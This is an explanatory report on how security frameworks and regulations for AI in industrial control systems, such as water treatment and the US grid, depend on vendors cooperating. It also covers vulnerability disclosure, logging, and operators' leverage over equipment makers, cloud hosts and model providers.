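# Vendor cooperation assumptions in AI security frameworks for industrial systems

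## Industrial control systems, the AI added to them, and who supplies what

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes, such as pumping water, generating power or manufacturing goods. The operator is the organisation that runs the plant and is responsible for its safety. It buys most of its equipment from vendors, which here include equipment makers, integrators, cloud hosts and artificial intelligence (AI) companies. Vendors now add AI to that equipment, and governments and standards bodies publish frameworks (standards, regulations and guidance documents) on how to secure the AI.

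Under many of these frameworks, operators have to do things they can't do without a vendor's help, such as acting on vulnerabilities the vendor knows about, examining records on the vendor's servers, and testing software the vendor owns. A framework contains a cooperation assumption when it relies on this help but neither compels the vendor to provide it nor offers an alternative if the vendor doesn't. How much harm a vendor can do by not cooperating depends on the plant, particularly on which systems the AI can reach and how many companies supply it.

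### How a control loop works

The basic unit of industrial control is the loop. According to NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), the main US government reference on the subject, a sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to a controller. The controller uses that value and a setpoint, the target it tries to hold, to calculate a correction. An actuator, such as a valve, motor or circuit breaker, carries out the correction. The process responds, and the sensor measures again.

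Take a water plant that adds chlorine to kill microbes. An analyser at the outlet measures how much chlorine remains in the water. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer in a cabinet near the pumps, reads the figure and speeds up or slows down a dosing pump. In its simplest form the rule is

*u* = *u*₀ + *K*(*r* − *y*)

where *y* is the measured chlorine, *r* the setpoint, *u* the pump speed, *u*₀ the pump's normal speed and *K* the strength of the controller's reaction to an error. If the setpoint is 1.0 milligrams per litre and the analyser reads 0.8, the bracket is positive and the pump speeds up. Real controllers add terms for how long an error has lasted and how fast it is changing. Even so, there are only a few ways to alter the dose: falsify *y*, move *r*, rewrite the rule, or take over the pump directly.

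The margin for error in chlorine dosing is narrow. Too little chlorine leaves dangerous microbes alive, and too much creates by-products linked to cancer and heart disease, according to *Smarter Chlorination* (2026) by the technology company Cognizant. The effect of a dose also appears later and downstream, because the water keeps moving and the chlorine decays on the way.

Plant staff watch the loop and change its setpoints through a screen called the human-machine interface. Loops can also nest, with a value from one loop determining the setpoint of the next. An AI optimiser is easy to add as another source of setpoints, because a PLC can accept a setpoint in much the same way whether it comes from a person, another loop or a distant cloud service.

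### The levels of a plant

Engineers usually draw a plant as a stack of levels called the Purdue model, with the physical process at the bottom and the office at the top. The table below applies these levels to the water plant. Its last column follows a list in December 2025 joint guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies.

| Level | What sits there | At the water plant | Typical AI use |
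|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Chlorine analyser, dosing pump | Source of data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers | The PLC that runs the pump | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies or balance loads |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Control-room screens and alarms | Early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | The historian, a database of past readings | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to staff |
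| 4–5 | Business networks | Purchasing, billing, reports | Language models and AI agents working on office tasks or exported plant data |

Much of the model's security value comes from the borders between levels. Firewalls let through only the traffic that each level needs, and a buffer network keeps the plant and office networks from connecting directly. A cloud AI service is outside all of these levels. It can receive readings through outbound data alone, but if it sets the chlorine dose, its commands must travel inward through every border to the PLC at level 1.

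### Old equipment and a single supplier

Office computers last three to five years, but NIST puts the usual life of OT components at 10 to 15 years and sometimes longer. A controller may therefore still be in use after support for its operating system ends. Patching is slow because both the vendor and the operator need to test an update, the plant may have to validate the system again afterwards, and staff have to plan any outage days or weeks ahead. Rebooting a machine to see whether that fixes a problem, which is routine in an office, can stop production in a plant.

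Plants also have different security priorities from offices. Office security puts the confidentiality and integrity of data first, while plant security puts human safety first and protection of the process second. NIST treats any security measure that impairs safety as unacceptable. For example, locking a screen after three wrong passwords is sensible in an accounts department but could be dangerous in a control room during a chlorine leak. Many older plant devices also lack encryption, error logging and other features that security staff elsewhere take for granted.

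An operator depends on its vendor even before AI is added to the control system. One company usually supports the system and also tends to make the software changes. NIST notes that licences and service agreements sometimes forbid third-party security products, and that an operator who installs outside software without the vendor's approval can lose support.

A survey by the SANS Institute, a US training and research organisation, suggests how much industrial operators depend on their automation vendors. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) reports that SANS asked 696 practitioners what would happen if their main automation vendor disappeared tomorrow. Ten per cent said they could operate indefinitely, and 58% said they would be down within a year. Only 15% said their critical processes could maintain safe production in manual mode for more than 48 hours, and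 40% did not know. The respondents are the people who would have to run the plants, but they were estimating the effects of events they had not experienced.

### Where AI has entered

Predictive maintenance is the least risky use of AI in these systems. A model uses past measurements, such as a generator's temperatures and vibration, to forecast when a part will fail. It needs to read data but not write any. The December 2025 guidance gives an invented example in which the model should detect generator failures 30 days ahead, and the risk it lists is that staff replace equipment too early. A missed failure would cost more than an early replacement, though the ordinary controls would still be running the machine.

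Operator assistants advise staff on what to do now. Usalco, a supplier of water treatment chemicals, sells a platform on which plant staff can model the effect of a dose change before making it, as WaterWorld's *Usalco launches digital solutions division to expand AI-driven water treatment optimization* reports. The company stresses that a human stays in the loop. At the water plant, the service would recommend 1.1 milligrams per litre and a person would decide whether to enter it.

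An optimiser writes the setpoint itself, which is roughly how K-water, South Korea's state water company, runs its Hwaseong plant. According to slides from the Korea Green Growth Trust Fund (2025), the system uses the chlorine remaining in two basins, the current injection rate and the temperature to predict how long water will stay in the sedimentation basin and how much chlorine will evaporate, then produces a new injection rate. Visitors from AWWA, the American Water Works Association, found AI also running the inlet valves, filtration and energy use. A summary by the Tokyo Metropolitan Government describes human involvement in the chemical rates as minimal at the plant, which has 25 employees and a capacity of 260,000 cubic metres a day.

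K-water finished its pilot at Hwaseong in April 2022 and planned to extend the system to 43 plants by the end of 2024, according to K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant*. The World Economic Forum credited the approach with cutting K-water's chemical use by 19%, in an award citation that appears in Aquatech's *K-Water teams up with OpenAI for water management*. An award citation is weaker evidence than an audit, but a saving of that size explains the appeal. The city of Daejeon announced that an AI system for injecting coagulant, the chemical that makes dirt clump together, would be fully operational from May 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*. The company RLCore markets an optimiser that keeps learning while it works alongside a plant's existing controls, so its behaviour may change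 in the months after an operator tests it, even if no one installs an update.

Operators can also acquire AI in equipment they bought for other reasons. Some OT devices now ship with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection to work. Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* describes plant-wide control systems that use built-in AI for process control, as well as employees who try public chatbots on their own initiative to improve a control system's performance. In the second case, the plant gains an AI supplier without its purchasing department, or perhaps its security team, knowing.

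The best available figures on how often AI can act on the industrial process come from a different SANS survey on AI threats to OT. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026) reports that 37% of organisations use or are piloting AI to automate, control or optimise production. Of the deployments already in operation, 26% have write access to the control systems, usually through the cloud, and for another 26% the respondent did not know whether the AI had write access.

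The first 26% is a share of operational deployments, and the second appears to be as well. Even if every organisation in the 37% counted as operational, confirmed write access would be present at only about one organisation in ten (0.26 × 0.37 ≈ 0.10). Neither the article nor the SANS Institute's own announcement, *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026), gives the number of respondents, so the margin of error is unknown. SANS also presented the results jointly with OPSWAT, which sells security products for industrial sites.

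The uncertainty among respondents is the more informative result, and a survey by Takepoint Research gives it some support. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports that only 11.9% of respondents to that survey had formally mapped and reviewed which AI decisions could directly affect physical processes, safety systems or continued operation. Two security vendors sponsored the Takepoint survey.

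### The companies behind one dose

Suppose the water plant buys an AI service to dose its chlorine. The operator, a town utility, signs a contract with an integrator, the engineering firm that assembles the control system and connects its parts. The integrator buys the PLC from an equipment vendor, which offers AI dosing as a subscription add-on. The equipment vendor runs this service on servers rented from a cloud host and builds it on an AI model from a model provider, the company that trains or hosts the model. The operator may also have a licence or support agreement with the equipment vendor, but it often has no contract with the cloud host or the model provider and may not know their names.

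Setting a single dose involves most of these suppliers. The analyser's reading goes from the PLC to the control-room software, through a gateway to the cloud, and into the model. The new setpoint returns by the same route, and each company sees its own part of that route.

| Party | Has a contract with | What it alone can readily see |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Integrator, often the equipment vendor | The water itself: laboratory samples, the state of the pump, what staff did that night |
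| Integrator | Operator, equipment vendor | How it joined the parts, and which connections it left open |
| Equipment vendor | Integrator, cloud host, model provider | The source code of the PLC and the add-on, and fault reports from other customers |
| Cloud host | Equipment vendor | Activity on the underlying servers and who administered them |
| Model provider | Equipment vendor | How it trained the model, when it changed the model, and what its own tests found |

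Suppose the chlorine setpoint jumps from 1.0 to 2.5 at 2:10 one morning. A faulty analyser may have given the model bad readings. The integrator may have left a connection open to outsiders, the add-on may have a bug, an intruder may have got into the cloud server, or the model provider may have swapped in a new version. The operator can check the analyser with a sample and a test kit. To check any of the other explanations, it needs records held by other companies, two of which have no obligation to the operator. The SANS report describes the same gap in general terms. According to Help Net Security's account of the report, no single party documents whether the combined system can send commands to the controls.

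Real projects involve this many organizations. Wastewater Digest's *Stantec to lead WRF project applying AI to wastewater operations* describes an operator assistant that involves an engineering firm, a separate AI company, a research foundation and two utilities. At Hwaseong, three companies supply the video monitoring alone, according to Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*.

Bluefield Research's *K-water Builds Global Momentum with AI-Powered Solutions* (2025) records that K-water announced a collaboration with OpenAI in October 2025 to develop language models for the water sector and frameworks for autonomous plant operation. A national water company can deal directly with a model provider, but a town utility probably can't and will have to accept whatever terms its equipment vendor passes on.

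### Vulnerabilities, advisories and logs

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner does not want. Suppose a researcher finds that the gateway at the water plant accepts a new setpoint without checking who sent it. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher reports the flaw privately to the equipment vendor and publishes it only after the vendor has a fix or an agreed deadline has passed. The delay gives the vendor time to repair the product before attackers read about the flaw.

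The flaw normally receives a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. The number consists of the letters CVE, a year and a serial number, and it lets the researcher, the vendor and operators confirm that they are referring to the same flaw. The vendor or a government agency then publishes an advisory, a notice that describes the vulnerability, lists the affected products and versions, and explains what to do. For the gateway, the remedy might be to install a new version, or to block the connection at the firewall until the next planned outage.

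An advisory helps an operator only if the operator knows which components its products contain. The flaw may be in a small piece of free software that the gateway's maker copied from elsewhere, and the advisory may name that component but not the gateway. The operator can check the name against a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the components inside a product. Some SBOMs also list AI models and the data behind them, so one for the dosing service would at least show that a model provider is involved.

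A log is a time-stamped record of events, such as who signed in or which program wrote which value. The water plant's control-room log would show the setpoint changing to 2.5 at ten past two. Other logs on the vendors' machines, if anyone kept them, would show which readings the model received, which version of the model answered and which account was active on the server.

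## Where security frameworks depend on the vendor

The operator can read its own control-room log at any time, but it has to ask other companies for the records on their machines. Much of the published advice on securing AI in plants only recommends asking. Such advice contains a cooperation assumption only if it also leaves the vendor free to refuse and gives the operator no other way to get the same protection.

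A law that fines vendors for hiding flaws relies on their help but doesn't assume they will give it voluntarily, because it compels them to. A rule that operators must record every setpoint that reaches a PLC requires no help from anyone outside the plant.

A vendor that fails to help differs from a compromised vendor, whose systems an intruder has taken over, and from a malicious vendor, which sets out to harm its customers. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which approves security standards for the US grid, warns of suppliers whose governments can force them to collect customers' data through spyware hidden in their products (FERC, 2025). Cutting the vendor's connection is a sensible defence against spyware or an intruder, but it does not help when a vendor does not respond, and it may also cut off the updates and fault diagnosis that the operator wanted.

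### Four reasons a vendor may not help

Some vendors can't help because they don't have the information. The equipment vendor behind the chlorine service may never have received the model provider's test results, or the cloud host may have deleted its logs before anyone asked for them. The equipment vendor may not even know that the model has changed. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* (2026) points out that a model update can alter an AI tool's behaviour without altering the baseline, the record of software and settings that a utility uses to track changes.

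Some vendors could help but choose not to, perhaps because they fear a lawsuit or want to protect a trade secret. CISA's *Secure by Demand* (2025), a guide to buying OT products, gives some commercial examples. A manufacturer may keep the plant's data in a store that the owner can't open, write a warranty that restricts vulnerability testing more than safety requires, or charge extra for security functions.

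The law may also bar a willing vendor from helping. On August 26, 2026, the White House declared a national emergency over foreign-produced equipment for the US grid. According to Ampyx Cyber's *Bulk-Power System Executive Order 2026* (2026), the energy secretary can now prohibit transactions that pose an undue risk if a supplier controlled by certain foreign entities provides the equipment or its software, maintenance or remote access. A contract that predates the order does not exempt a transaction. Ampyx Cyber's *EO 14421 RFI* (2026) explains that installed equipment is not exempt either, so the government could make a utility disconnect it. Implementing rules are due on December 24, 2026, though the order leaves the energy department some room to decide whether it needs them.

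Some vendors no longer exist or have dropped the product. CISA recommends open standards partly because buyers could otherwise be stuck with unsupported equipment when the manufacturer goes out of business. The SANS respondents who expected to be down within a year of losing their main automation vendor were considering this kind of loss.

A contract penalty may persuade a reluctant vendor to cooperate, but it can't recover deleted records, override a government order or get work out of a dissolved company. When a vendor doesn't answer an email, operators often won't know which of these is the reason.

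### The December 2025 principles for AI in OT

The most direct official advice on AI in plants is the joint guidance from CISA, ASD's ACSC and agencies in five other countries. It relies on vendors most in section 2.3, which covers the role of OT vendors. Under that section, operators should require an SBOM, find out where the vendor hosts its models, and negotiate contracts that give them explicit details of AI features. They should also ask whether the product can run on site without constant access to the vendor's cloud.

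Section 2.3 also states that the AI vendor should disclose any sign that its AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. If the model provider discovered that its model overdoses chlorine whenever the analyser sends the same reading twice, the town utility ought to hear about it under this clause. But the clause sets out a duty for vendors in a document for operators, and the warning would have to pass from the model provider through the equipment vendor to the utility.

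Another item in the same section is more likely to work when a vendor doesn't respond. It recommends that operators specify when AI features can be turned off, and that they control the off switch themselves. The vendor has to build the switch, but the operator can later use it without the vendor's help.

In section 2.4, the agencies acknowledge that a lack of transparency could hide functions that make outside connections or change engineering work. They recommend that cloud contracts include clauses on incident response and audits, and that cloud providers supply detailed documents on their security obligations for AI. A utility that rents its own servers can follow this advice, but the town utility has no contract with the cloud host and therefore no clauses to check.

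Under Section 3.2, an operator can either audit the AI system's security or obtain proof that the vendor has done so. This may be a real choice when the model runs inside the plant, but when it runs on someone else's servers, the operator needs the vendor to permit the audit or supply the proof.

Section 3.3 recommends testing AI on separate equipment before using it in production, or working with vendors to understand their tests. An operator can do some of the testing alone, but the second option requires the vendor's cooperation. The town utility, for example, could connect the dosing service to a spare PLC and a simulated basin and check the setpoints the service returns. The results would apply only to the model version tested, so the utility would need notice of any new version to know when to repeat the test.

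Under Section 4.1, on monitoring, operators should list their AI components, log inputs and outputs, set safe limits and hold regular reviews with vendors and others. Most of this is work for plant staff. The list is harder to complete, because operators can't include AI that came inside other equipment unless someone tells them about it or they find it.

The disclaimer at the end of the document makes every action in it voluntary for both operators and vendors. A vendor that ignores section 2.3 breaches a duty only if a contract or law imposes the same requirement.

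The agencies also direct operators to NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, which is equally voluntary. It does recommend contingency processes for failures or incidents in third-party AI that organisations judge high-risk. But it isn't specific to industrial plants, so operators have to work out for themselves what the contingency should be for a chlorine pump, for example.

### Secure by Demand and the idea of ownership

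CISA published *Secure by Demand* in January 2025 with the European Commission and partners from much the same group of countries. It covers OT products in general and lists 12 elements that buyers should look for, such as strong authentication, open standards and free security patches.

The "Ownership" element comes closest to removing the assumption that the vendor will cooperate. It holds that operators should have full autonomy over the product, including maintenance and changes. Buyers should ask whether their staff can do what they need to without the vendor, whether local engineering firms can take on support contracts, and whether the warranty lets the plant add firewalls and monitoring. CISA accepts some dependence on vendors, but considers a support contract a problem if no one knows who is responsible for the system, if the buyer became dependent unintentionally, or if the product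 forces unnecessary dependence.

Much of the guide replaces continuing vendor help with features that the operator buys once. For example, CISA wants logs included in the baseline version of the product, on by default and in an open format. If the gateway at the water plant records its own logins and setpoint changes, the utility never has to ask the vendor for that record. Similarly, if plant staff can restore backups themselves, the utility doesn't have to ask the vendor to do it.

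Vendors can't provide other forms of help at the time of purchase. When a researcher finds a flaw six years later, someone who knows the source code has to write the patch. CISA also relies on the manufacturer for this, and calls it essential that operators can depend on mature processes for handling vulnerabilities. A cloud AI service is even harder for operators to own because they never possess the model, though they can own the gateway and the switch that turns the service off.

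### IEC 62443 divides the work by role

IEC 62443 is an international series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, with separate parts for different types of organisation. Part 2-1 covers the operator's security programme, and part 2-4 covers the integrators and maintenance firms that work on the system. Part 4-1 sets out how a manufacturer should develop and support its products, including how it handles reported flaws and issues updates. Part 4-2 lists the technical security features that a component such as a PLC should have.

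This is clearer than telling the operator to "work with vendors" because it assigns each job to someone, but the jobs still depend on one another. The utility's programme under part 2-1 includes patching, and the patches come from the process its equipment vendor runs under part 4-1. If the vendor stops running that process, the utility is still responsible for patching but has no patch to install.

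A standards body can't make a manufacturer follow a standard. Customers can require it by contract and legislatures by law, and a certification body can withhold a certificate. CISA tells buyers to look for manufacturers that have adopted the series, which is a sensible way to choose between products. But certification of a component's features doesn't commit the manufacturer to answering an operator's questions after an incident.

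The series has no separate role for the model provider. Part 4-1 requires the equipment vendor to manage the security of components from other suppliers, so in principle the vendor is responsible for the model. It is less certain how well this works for a model that changes after delivery. CISA and ASD's ACSC observe in section 3.4 of their principles that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing, and they list the lack of AI standards for OT as a problem.

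### NERC CIP-013 makes the utility ask

The guidance discussed so far is optional, and companies have to follow IEC 62443 only if something else requires it. The US grid has mandatory standards, which the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves. Both can enforce them. The supply chain standard, CIP-013, applies to systems that NERC's rules class as high or medium impact, based on the harm their loss or misuse could do to the grid.

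Version 2 has been in force since October 2022. It requires utilities to have a plan for six matters when they buy equipment and services:

- notice from vendors of incidents that put the utility at risk
- coordinated responses to those incidents
- notice when a vendor's staff should lose their access
- disclosure of known vulnerabilities
- checks that software is genuine and intact
- coordinated controls on remote access by vendors

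Nearly all of these measures require action from the vendor. Even the software check usually needs a signature or a reference value from the vendor to compare against.

Utilities must carry out the plan, but a note to that requirement excludes contract terms and "vendor performance and adherence to a contract" from its scope. NERC's *CIP-013-3* (2024), a draft that marks each change from version 2, leaves the note unchanged. Utilities can use correspondence as evidence that they carried out their plans. A utility could therefore ask a vendor for vulnerability disclosures, receive none, keep the emails as evidence and still comply with this part of the standard.

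NERC expects more than that, at least in its advice. When utilities asked what to do if a vendor won't comply, NERC answered that they remain responsible and should have their own control in place (reproduced in Alrich, 2021). For instance, if a vendor doesn't report incidents, the utility might monitor public alerts from government cyber response teams. This fallback sits outside the standard and works only for incidents that someone has made public.

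The next version, CIP-013-3, won't close the gap because it is part of a set of revisions that mainly concern virtual machines, which let several systems share the same hardware. FERC's *NOPR RM24-8 supporting statement* (2025) lists CIP-013-3 among the standards under review in the case, and FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), issued in March, approved 11 revised standards. They take effect in 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026).

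In September 2024, FERC proposed a rule that would have gone further by requiring utilities to validate the completeness and accuracy of what vendors tell them during a purchase. In the first round of comments, Amazon Web Services and NERC supported the proposal, while public power utilities and trade associations opposed it. After a workshop in March 2025, most of those who commented again were opposed, and FERC dropped the proposal that September. Opponents said that auditors would have trouble checking compliance, that outside certification was costly and not always ready for use, and that utilities lacked leverage over vendors. FERC still agreed that relying on vendors' answers without examining them is a security risk.

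FERC did order other changes, and NERC is now drafting them as CIP-013-4. *2025-06 Project Update* (Johnson, 2026) describes a draft that would require utilities to repeat a risk assessment before deploying a product if the last one was more than 24 months old for high-impact systems, or 36 months for medium-impact ones. Utilities would also have to reassess products already in use, and document, track and respond to the risks they find. NERC has to finish by May 2027. Trade associations had asked how a utility could make a vendor answer a reassessment on time. FERC replied that a utility that finds a risk under an existing contract would not have to respond in any particular way, as long as its response fits its own plan and at least records and tracks the risk. The utility could therefore document a risk without ever getting the vendor's answers to its questions.

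Some plants are outside CIP-013 because it imposes no duties on operators with only low-impact systems. Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* (2026) describes audits in which affiliates and outside companies controlled several operators' generation from a single point. The combined systems met the test for medium impact, but each operator had rated itself low. The auditors also found AI tools increasingly embedded in the regulated networks. These tools were generally under control, but operators managed the tools' access differently.

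Low-impact sites have a newer duty that depends much less on vendors. CIP-003-9, in force since April 1, 2026, requires operators to identify active remote connections by vendors and to be able to disable them. Operators can do most of this with their own firewalls. The rule was partly a response to the 2020 breach of the software company SolarWinds, which showed how attackers could use trusted vendor connections on a large scale, according to pv magazine USA's *Navigating the new NERC requirements for vendor remote access* (2026). Because the rule is meant to protect against compromised vendors, a vendor that never connects and never answers would not make compliance harder.

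### The clauses side by side

The table lists what the main clauses require from a vendor. A "fallback" is an alternative named by the framework or its publisher, whether or not it fully replaces the vendor's help.

| Framework and clause | Act required of the vendor | Who can compel it | Fallback named |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA and ASD's ACSC, 2.3 | Disclose signs of bad AI advice; supply an SBOM; say where models run | The operator, if its contract includes the duty | None for missing information; an off switch for AI features |
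| CISA and ASD's ACSC, 2.4 | Document the security duties for a cloud AI service | The cloud host's direct customer, by contract | Return to ordinary automation or manual control |
| CISA and ASD's ACSC, 3.2 | Prove that it audits the AI | The operator, by contract | The operator's own audit, which may need permission |
| CISA and ASD's ACSC, 3.3 | Explain its testing | The operator, by contract | The operator's own tests |
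| CISA and ASD's ACSC, 4.1 | Take part in regular reviews | The operator, by contract | Logs of inputs and outputs; safe limits |
| CISA, Ownership | Let the operator maintain and examine the product | The buyer, mainly before purchase | Another manufacturer's product |
| CISA, Vulnerability management | Find, fix and publish flaws | The buyer by contract; regulators where a law applies | None for flaws the vendor keeps to itself |
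| IEC 62443-4-1 | Handle reported flaws and issue updates | A customer by contract; regulators where a law applies | The operator's compensating controls |
| NERC, CIP-013 | Report incidents and known vulnerabilities | The utility, by contract | None in the standard; public alerts in NERC's advice |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Supply information about third-party AI | The operator, by contract | A contingency process of the operator's own design |

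A contract is the usual source of compulsion in the third column, and it works only between the companies that signed it.

### Does the reliance make protection fragile?

A critic of these frameworks could argue from four premises:

1. The protection works only if the vendor acts.
2. The framework doesn't bind the vendor to act.
3. The operator has little leverage over the vendor after the purchase.
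4. The framework names no substitute.

If all four premises are true, a protection can fail even when everyone complies with the framework. An operator could adopt every clause, pass an audit and still learn nothing about a flaw that its vendor has known about for a year. The argument is valid, so its strength depends on how many protections the premises describe.

The first premise is false for much of the December 2025 principles. CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer designs that push data out of the plant without giving the AI system lasting inbound access. They want processes that can revert to ordinary automation or manual control, and thresholds at which the plant stops using the AI. They also suggest training staff to check the AI's output against other sensors, or against what they can see and hear. A town utility could do most of this without contacting its vendor, provided its equipment allows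 it. An outward-only data flow won't work for an optimiser that writes its own setpoints, unless a person enters the recommended dose instead.

Records of inputs and outputs fall in between. For the setpoint that jumped to 2.5 at 2:10, a gateway log might show a normal chlorine reading going out and the new setpoint coming back. The utility could then stop suspecting the analyser and investigate the service, though the rest of the evidence would still be on other companies' machines.

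The joint guidance is voluntary, and CIP-013 applies to organisations such as grid owners and operators but not to vendors. Other laws may still bind vendors. CISA notes that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes security by design mandatory for manufacturers of hardware and software products. Two operators that follow the same guidance can therefore have quite different protection, depending on where they buy.

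The best evidence on operators' leverage over vendors is the record of FERC's abandoned proposal. Much of it came from utilities and their associations, which would have borne the cost of the new rule and so had a reason to stress how weak they were. But FERC, which had made the proposal, dropped it after hearing them. The trade associations added that finding a new vendor or renegotiating a contract because of a risk assessment is often infeasible, which fits the survey answers about how long plants could run without their main supplier. Leverage isn't always low, though. A national company such as K-water has more than a town does, and any operator regains some when a contract comes up for renewal. Leverage doesn't help when the vendor has closed or is under a government ban.

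CISA advises operators to use their leverage before the purchase, while they still have it. If enough buyers insist on the 12 elements, manufacturers will have a reason to supply them. This fairly answers the complaint that voluntary guidance achieves nothing. A small utility can copy the questions into its tender, and a manufacturer that gets the same questions from buyers in several countries can't easily dismiss them as one customer's preference. Schneider Electric and Xylem, which both sell to industrial operators, contributed to the guide, so at least some vendors were willing to discuss these terms.

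Buyer demand changes this market slowly, however. If controllers last 10 to 15 years, a plant that bought them in 2024 may not choose again until between 2034 and 2039. Buyers also need a better competing product and a way to check the seller's answers, and many utilities told FERC they couldn't check them. The plant buys nothing directly from the model provider, so its pressure reaches the provider only through the equipment vendor. Demand is more likely to improve the next generation of equipment than to get answers about equipment already installed.

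The fourth premise is true of some protections and false of others, and the table shows roughly which. The frameworks name the old control loop, a manual procedure or a safe limit as substitutes for the AI's work, but they rarely name a substitute for what the vendor knows. After the 2:10 jump, the town utility can turn the service off and go back to the plain PLC rule, and the water will be safe to drink. But the utility will have no good basis for deciding whether to turn the service on again. The fragility argument holds for information that only the vendor has, such as undisclosed flaws, changes to the model and activity on the vendor's servers. It is much weaker for physical protection, as long as the operator has built the fallback.

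### Four companies that all have to help

To find out why the setpoint jumped, the utility may need answers from the integrator, the equipment vendor, the cloud host and the model provider. Suppose each of them cooperates 90% of the time. That figure is only an illustration. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all four cooperate is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.6561

or about 66%. For the utility to get a full set of answers 90% of the time, each company would have to cooperate about 97% of the time.

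The four companies' refusals are probably not independent, and the dependence could make full cooperation more or less likely. A single lawsuit, government order or cloud outage could stop several companies from answering at once. If the equipment vendor doesn't pass on the utility's questions, the cloud host and the model provider may never receive them. When refusals coincide like this, fewer incidents involve any refusal. If all four companies always refused together, the utility would get everything it asks for 90% of the time.

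After an accident, the company at fault has a reason to withhold its records, while the other three have a reason to share theirs, so refusals tend to come from one company at a time. If each company refused 10% of the time and their refusals never overlapped, the utility would get a full set of answers only 60% of the time. That figure would rise to 90% if all four always refused together, and it must be between 60% and 90% however their decisions are connected.

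The 90% figure may be the least reliable assumption in this calculation. A company that answers 90% of routine questions may answer far fewer after someone has been hurt, when its lawyers read the reply first. If each company's rate fell to 70%, the chance of hearing from all four, again assuming independence, would be about 24%.

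## The assumption that vendors will disclose vulnerabilities

When a researcher finds that a gateway at a town's water plant accepts setpoints from anyone, the utility usually learns of it only if several other people pass the information on. The evidence on disclosure is fairly good, because CISA has published advisories on industrial equipment since 2010 and researchers have recorded how vendors respond to their reports.

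### From the finder to the plant

If a vendor doesn't answer a vulnerability report, the finder can go to a coordinator such as CISA, which contacts vendors on finders' behalf and can publish an advisory without the vendor's cooperation. The vulnerability also needs a CVE number. Huff, Gandu and Novák (2025), in *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!*, count 467 organisations in 40 countries that can assign one, most of them software vendors. A vendor is therefore often the first to decide whether a flaw in its own product gets a number.

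A CVE record contains no instructions for dealing with the flaw, so operators rely on the advisory, which the vendor usually writes. Other manufacturers that use the affected component then need to check their own products, and operators have to match the advisory to their equipment.

| Step | Who has to act | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Finder and vendor | The vendor has no contact channel or never replies |
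| Assessment | Vendor | The vendor denies that the flaw is a flaw |
| Repair | Vendor | The fix takes months, or arrives without an explanation |
| Advisory | Vendor or coordinator | It offers no remedy that a running plant can use |
| Tracing | Makers of other products | Nobody checks which products share the component |
| Response | Operator | The advisory never reaches the plant, or staff can't match it to a device |

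### Vendors that don't reply

Wetzels, dos Santos and Ghafari (2023), in *Insecure by Design in the Backbone of Critical Infrastructure*, describe what happened when they reported 53 CVEs to industrial vendors. They examined 45 OT product families from ten major vendors, choosing products common among customers of Forescout, the security company where two of them worked. They took the software apart, had a second person check each finding, and found at least one trivial flaw in every product. More than a third of the CVEs exposed passwords or other credentials.

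Several years ago, one vendor never replied, and all the reports about its products went through CISA. A case from May 2026 followed the same course. *Vulnerability Advisory* (2026), by the security company Dream, describes four flaws in ScadaBR, a free program for monitoring and controlling industrial equipment. Together, the flaws let an attacker without a password take over the computer that runs ScadaBR. Dream reported them to CISA on March 10, and CISA published them 70 days later, on May 19.

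CISA (2026) listed the advisory in that day's bulletin. Its industrial team also assigned the CVE number for the most serious flaw, according to the CVE Program's *Missing authentication for critical function in ScadaBR* (2026). CISA noted that ScadaBR had not answered its requests to work on a remedy, according to a summary by ToolsLib, yet in the same advisory it invites users to contact ScadaBR's customer support. Tenable (2026), a security company that found two more flaws, couldn't reach the project either.

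ScadaBR was last released in September 2021, and nobody actively maintains it. Dream describes ScadaBR's users as mainly students, researchers, hobbyists and small sites, but CISA lists dams, energy, chemicals and water among the affected sectors. CISA could warn users in the vendor's place, but it couldn't write a patch.

A vendor that doesn't answer a request to coordinate may still be working on the problem. In August 2025, CISA reported that Dreame Technology had not responded to its request to coordinate over a flaw in the company's phone app. *2 Updates Published* (Coyle, 2026) reports that Dreame later released versions that fix the flaw. In the months between, a customer who read the advisory could not tell Dreame's lack of response from ScadaBR's.

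### Disputes over what counts as a flaw

Vendors that replied to Wetzels and colleagues sometimes rejected the findings. The researchers then asked for reasons and reviewed their own reports, and they accepted the vendor's view in fewer than five cases. On another 11 to 14 issues, the two sides never agreed, and the researchers published anyway. If each of those issues corresponds to one CVE, about a fifth to a quarter of the 53 CVEs remained in dispute.

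Most of these disputes involved just two vendors, so they don't show that the whole industry behaves this way. We also have only the researchers' account of them. Still, when a vendor denied that a problem existed, operators had a public CVE but no guidance from the company that knew the product best.

Yokogawa refused to assign a CVE number to a weakness in its STARDOM controllers, which don't use digital signatures to check that new firmware is genuine. Emerson did not regard five of the reported issues as vulnerabilities and issued no advisories for them. Some vendors argue that an insecure option is acceptable if it keeps old equipment working. This is reasonable in some plants, where removing the option could stop a production line. However, an operator who doesn't know about the option can't decide whether to accept the risk, and may instead spend time on a minor flaw that has a CVE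 number.

Security certificates don't make up for undisclosed vulnerabilities. Wetzels and colleagues found that 74% of the products they studied held at least one certificate, including some based on IEC 62443. Many certification tests check that a feature such as a login exists, but not whether an attacker can get around it. Auditors often lack the source code and the specifications of the vendor's private protocols, so they tend to leave those parts out of the audit.

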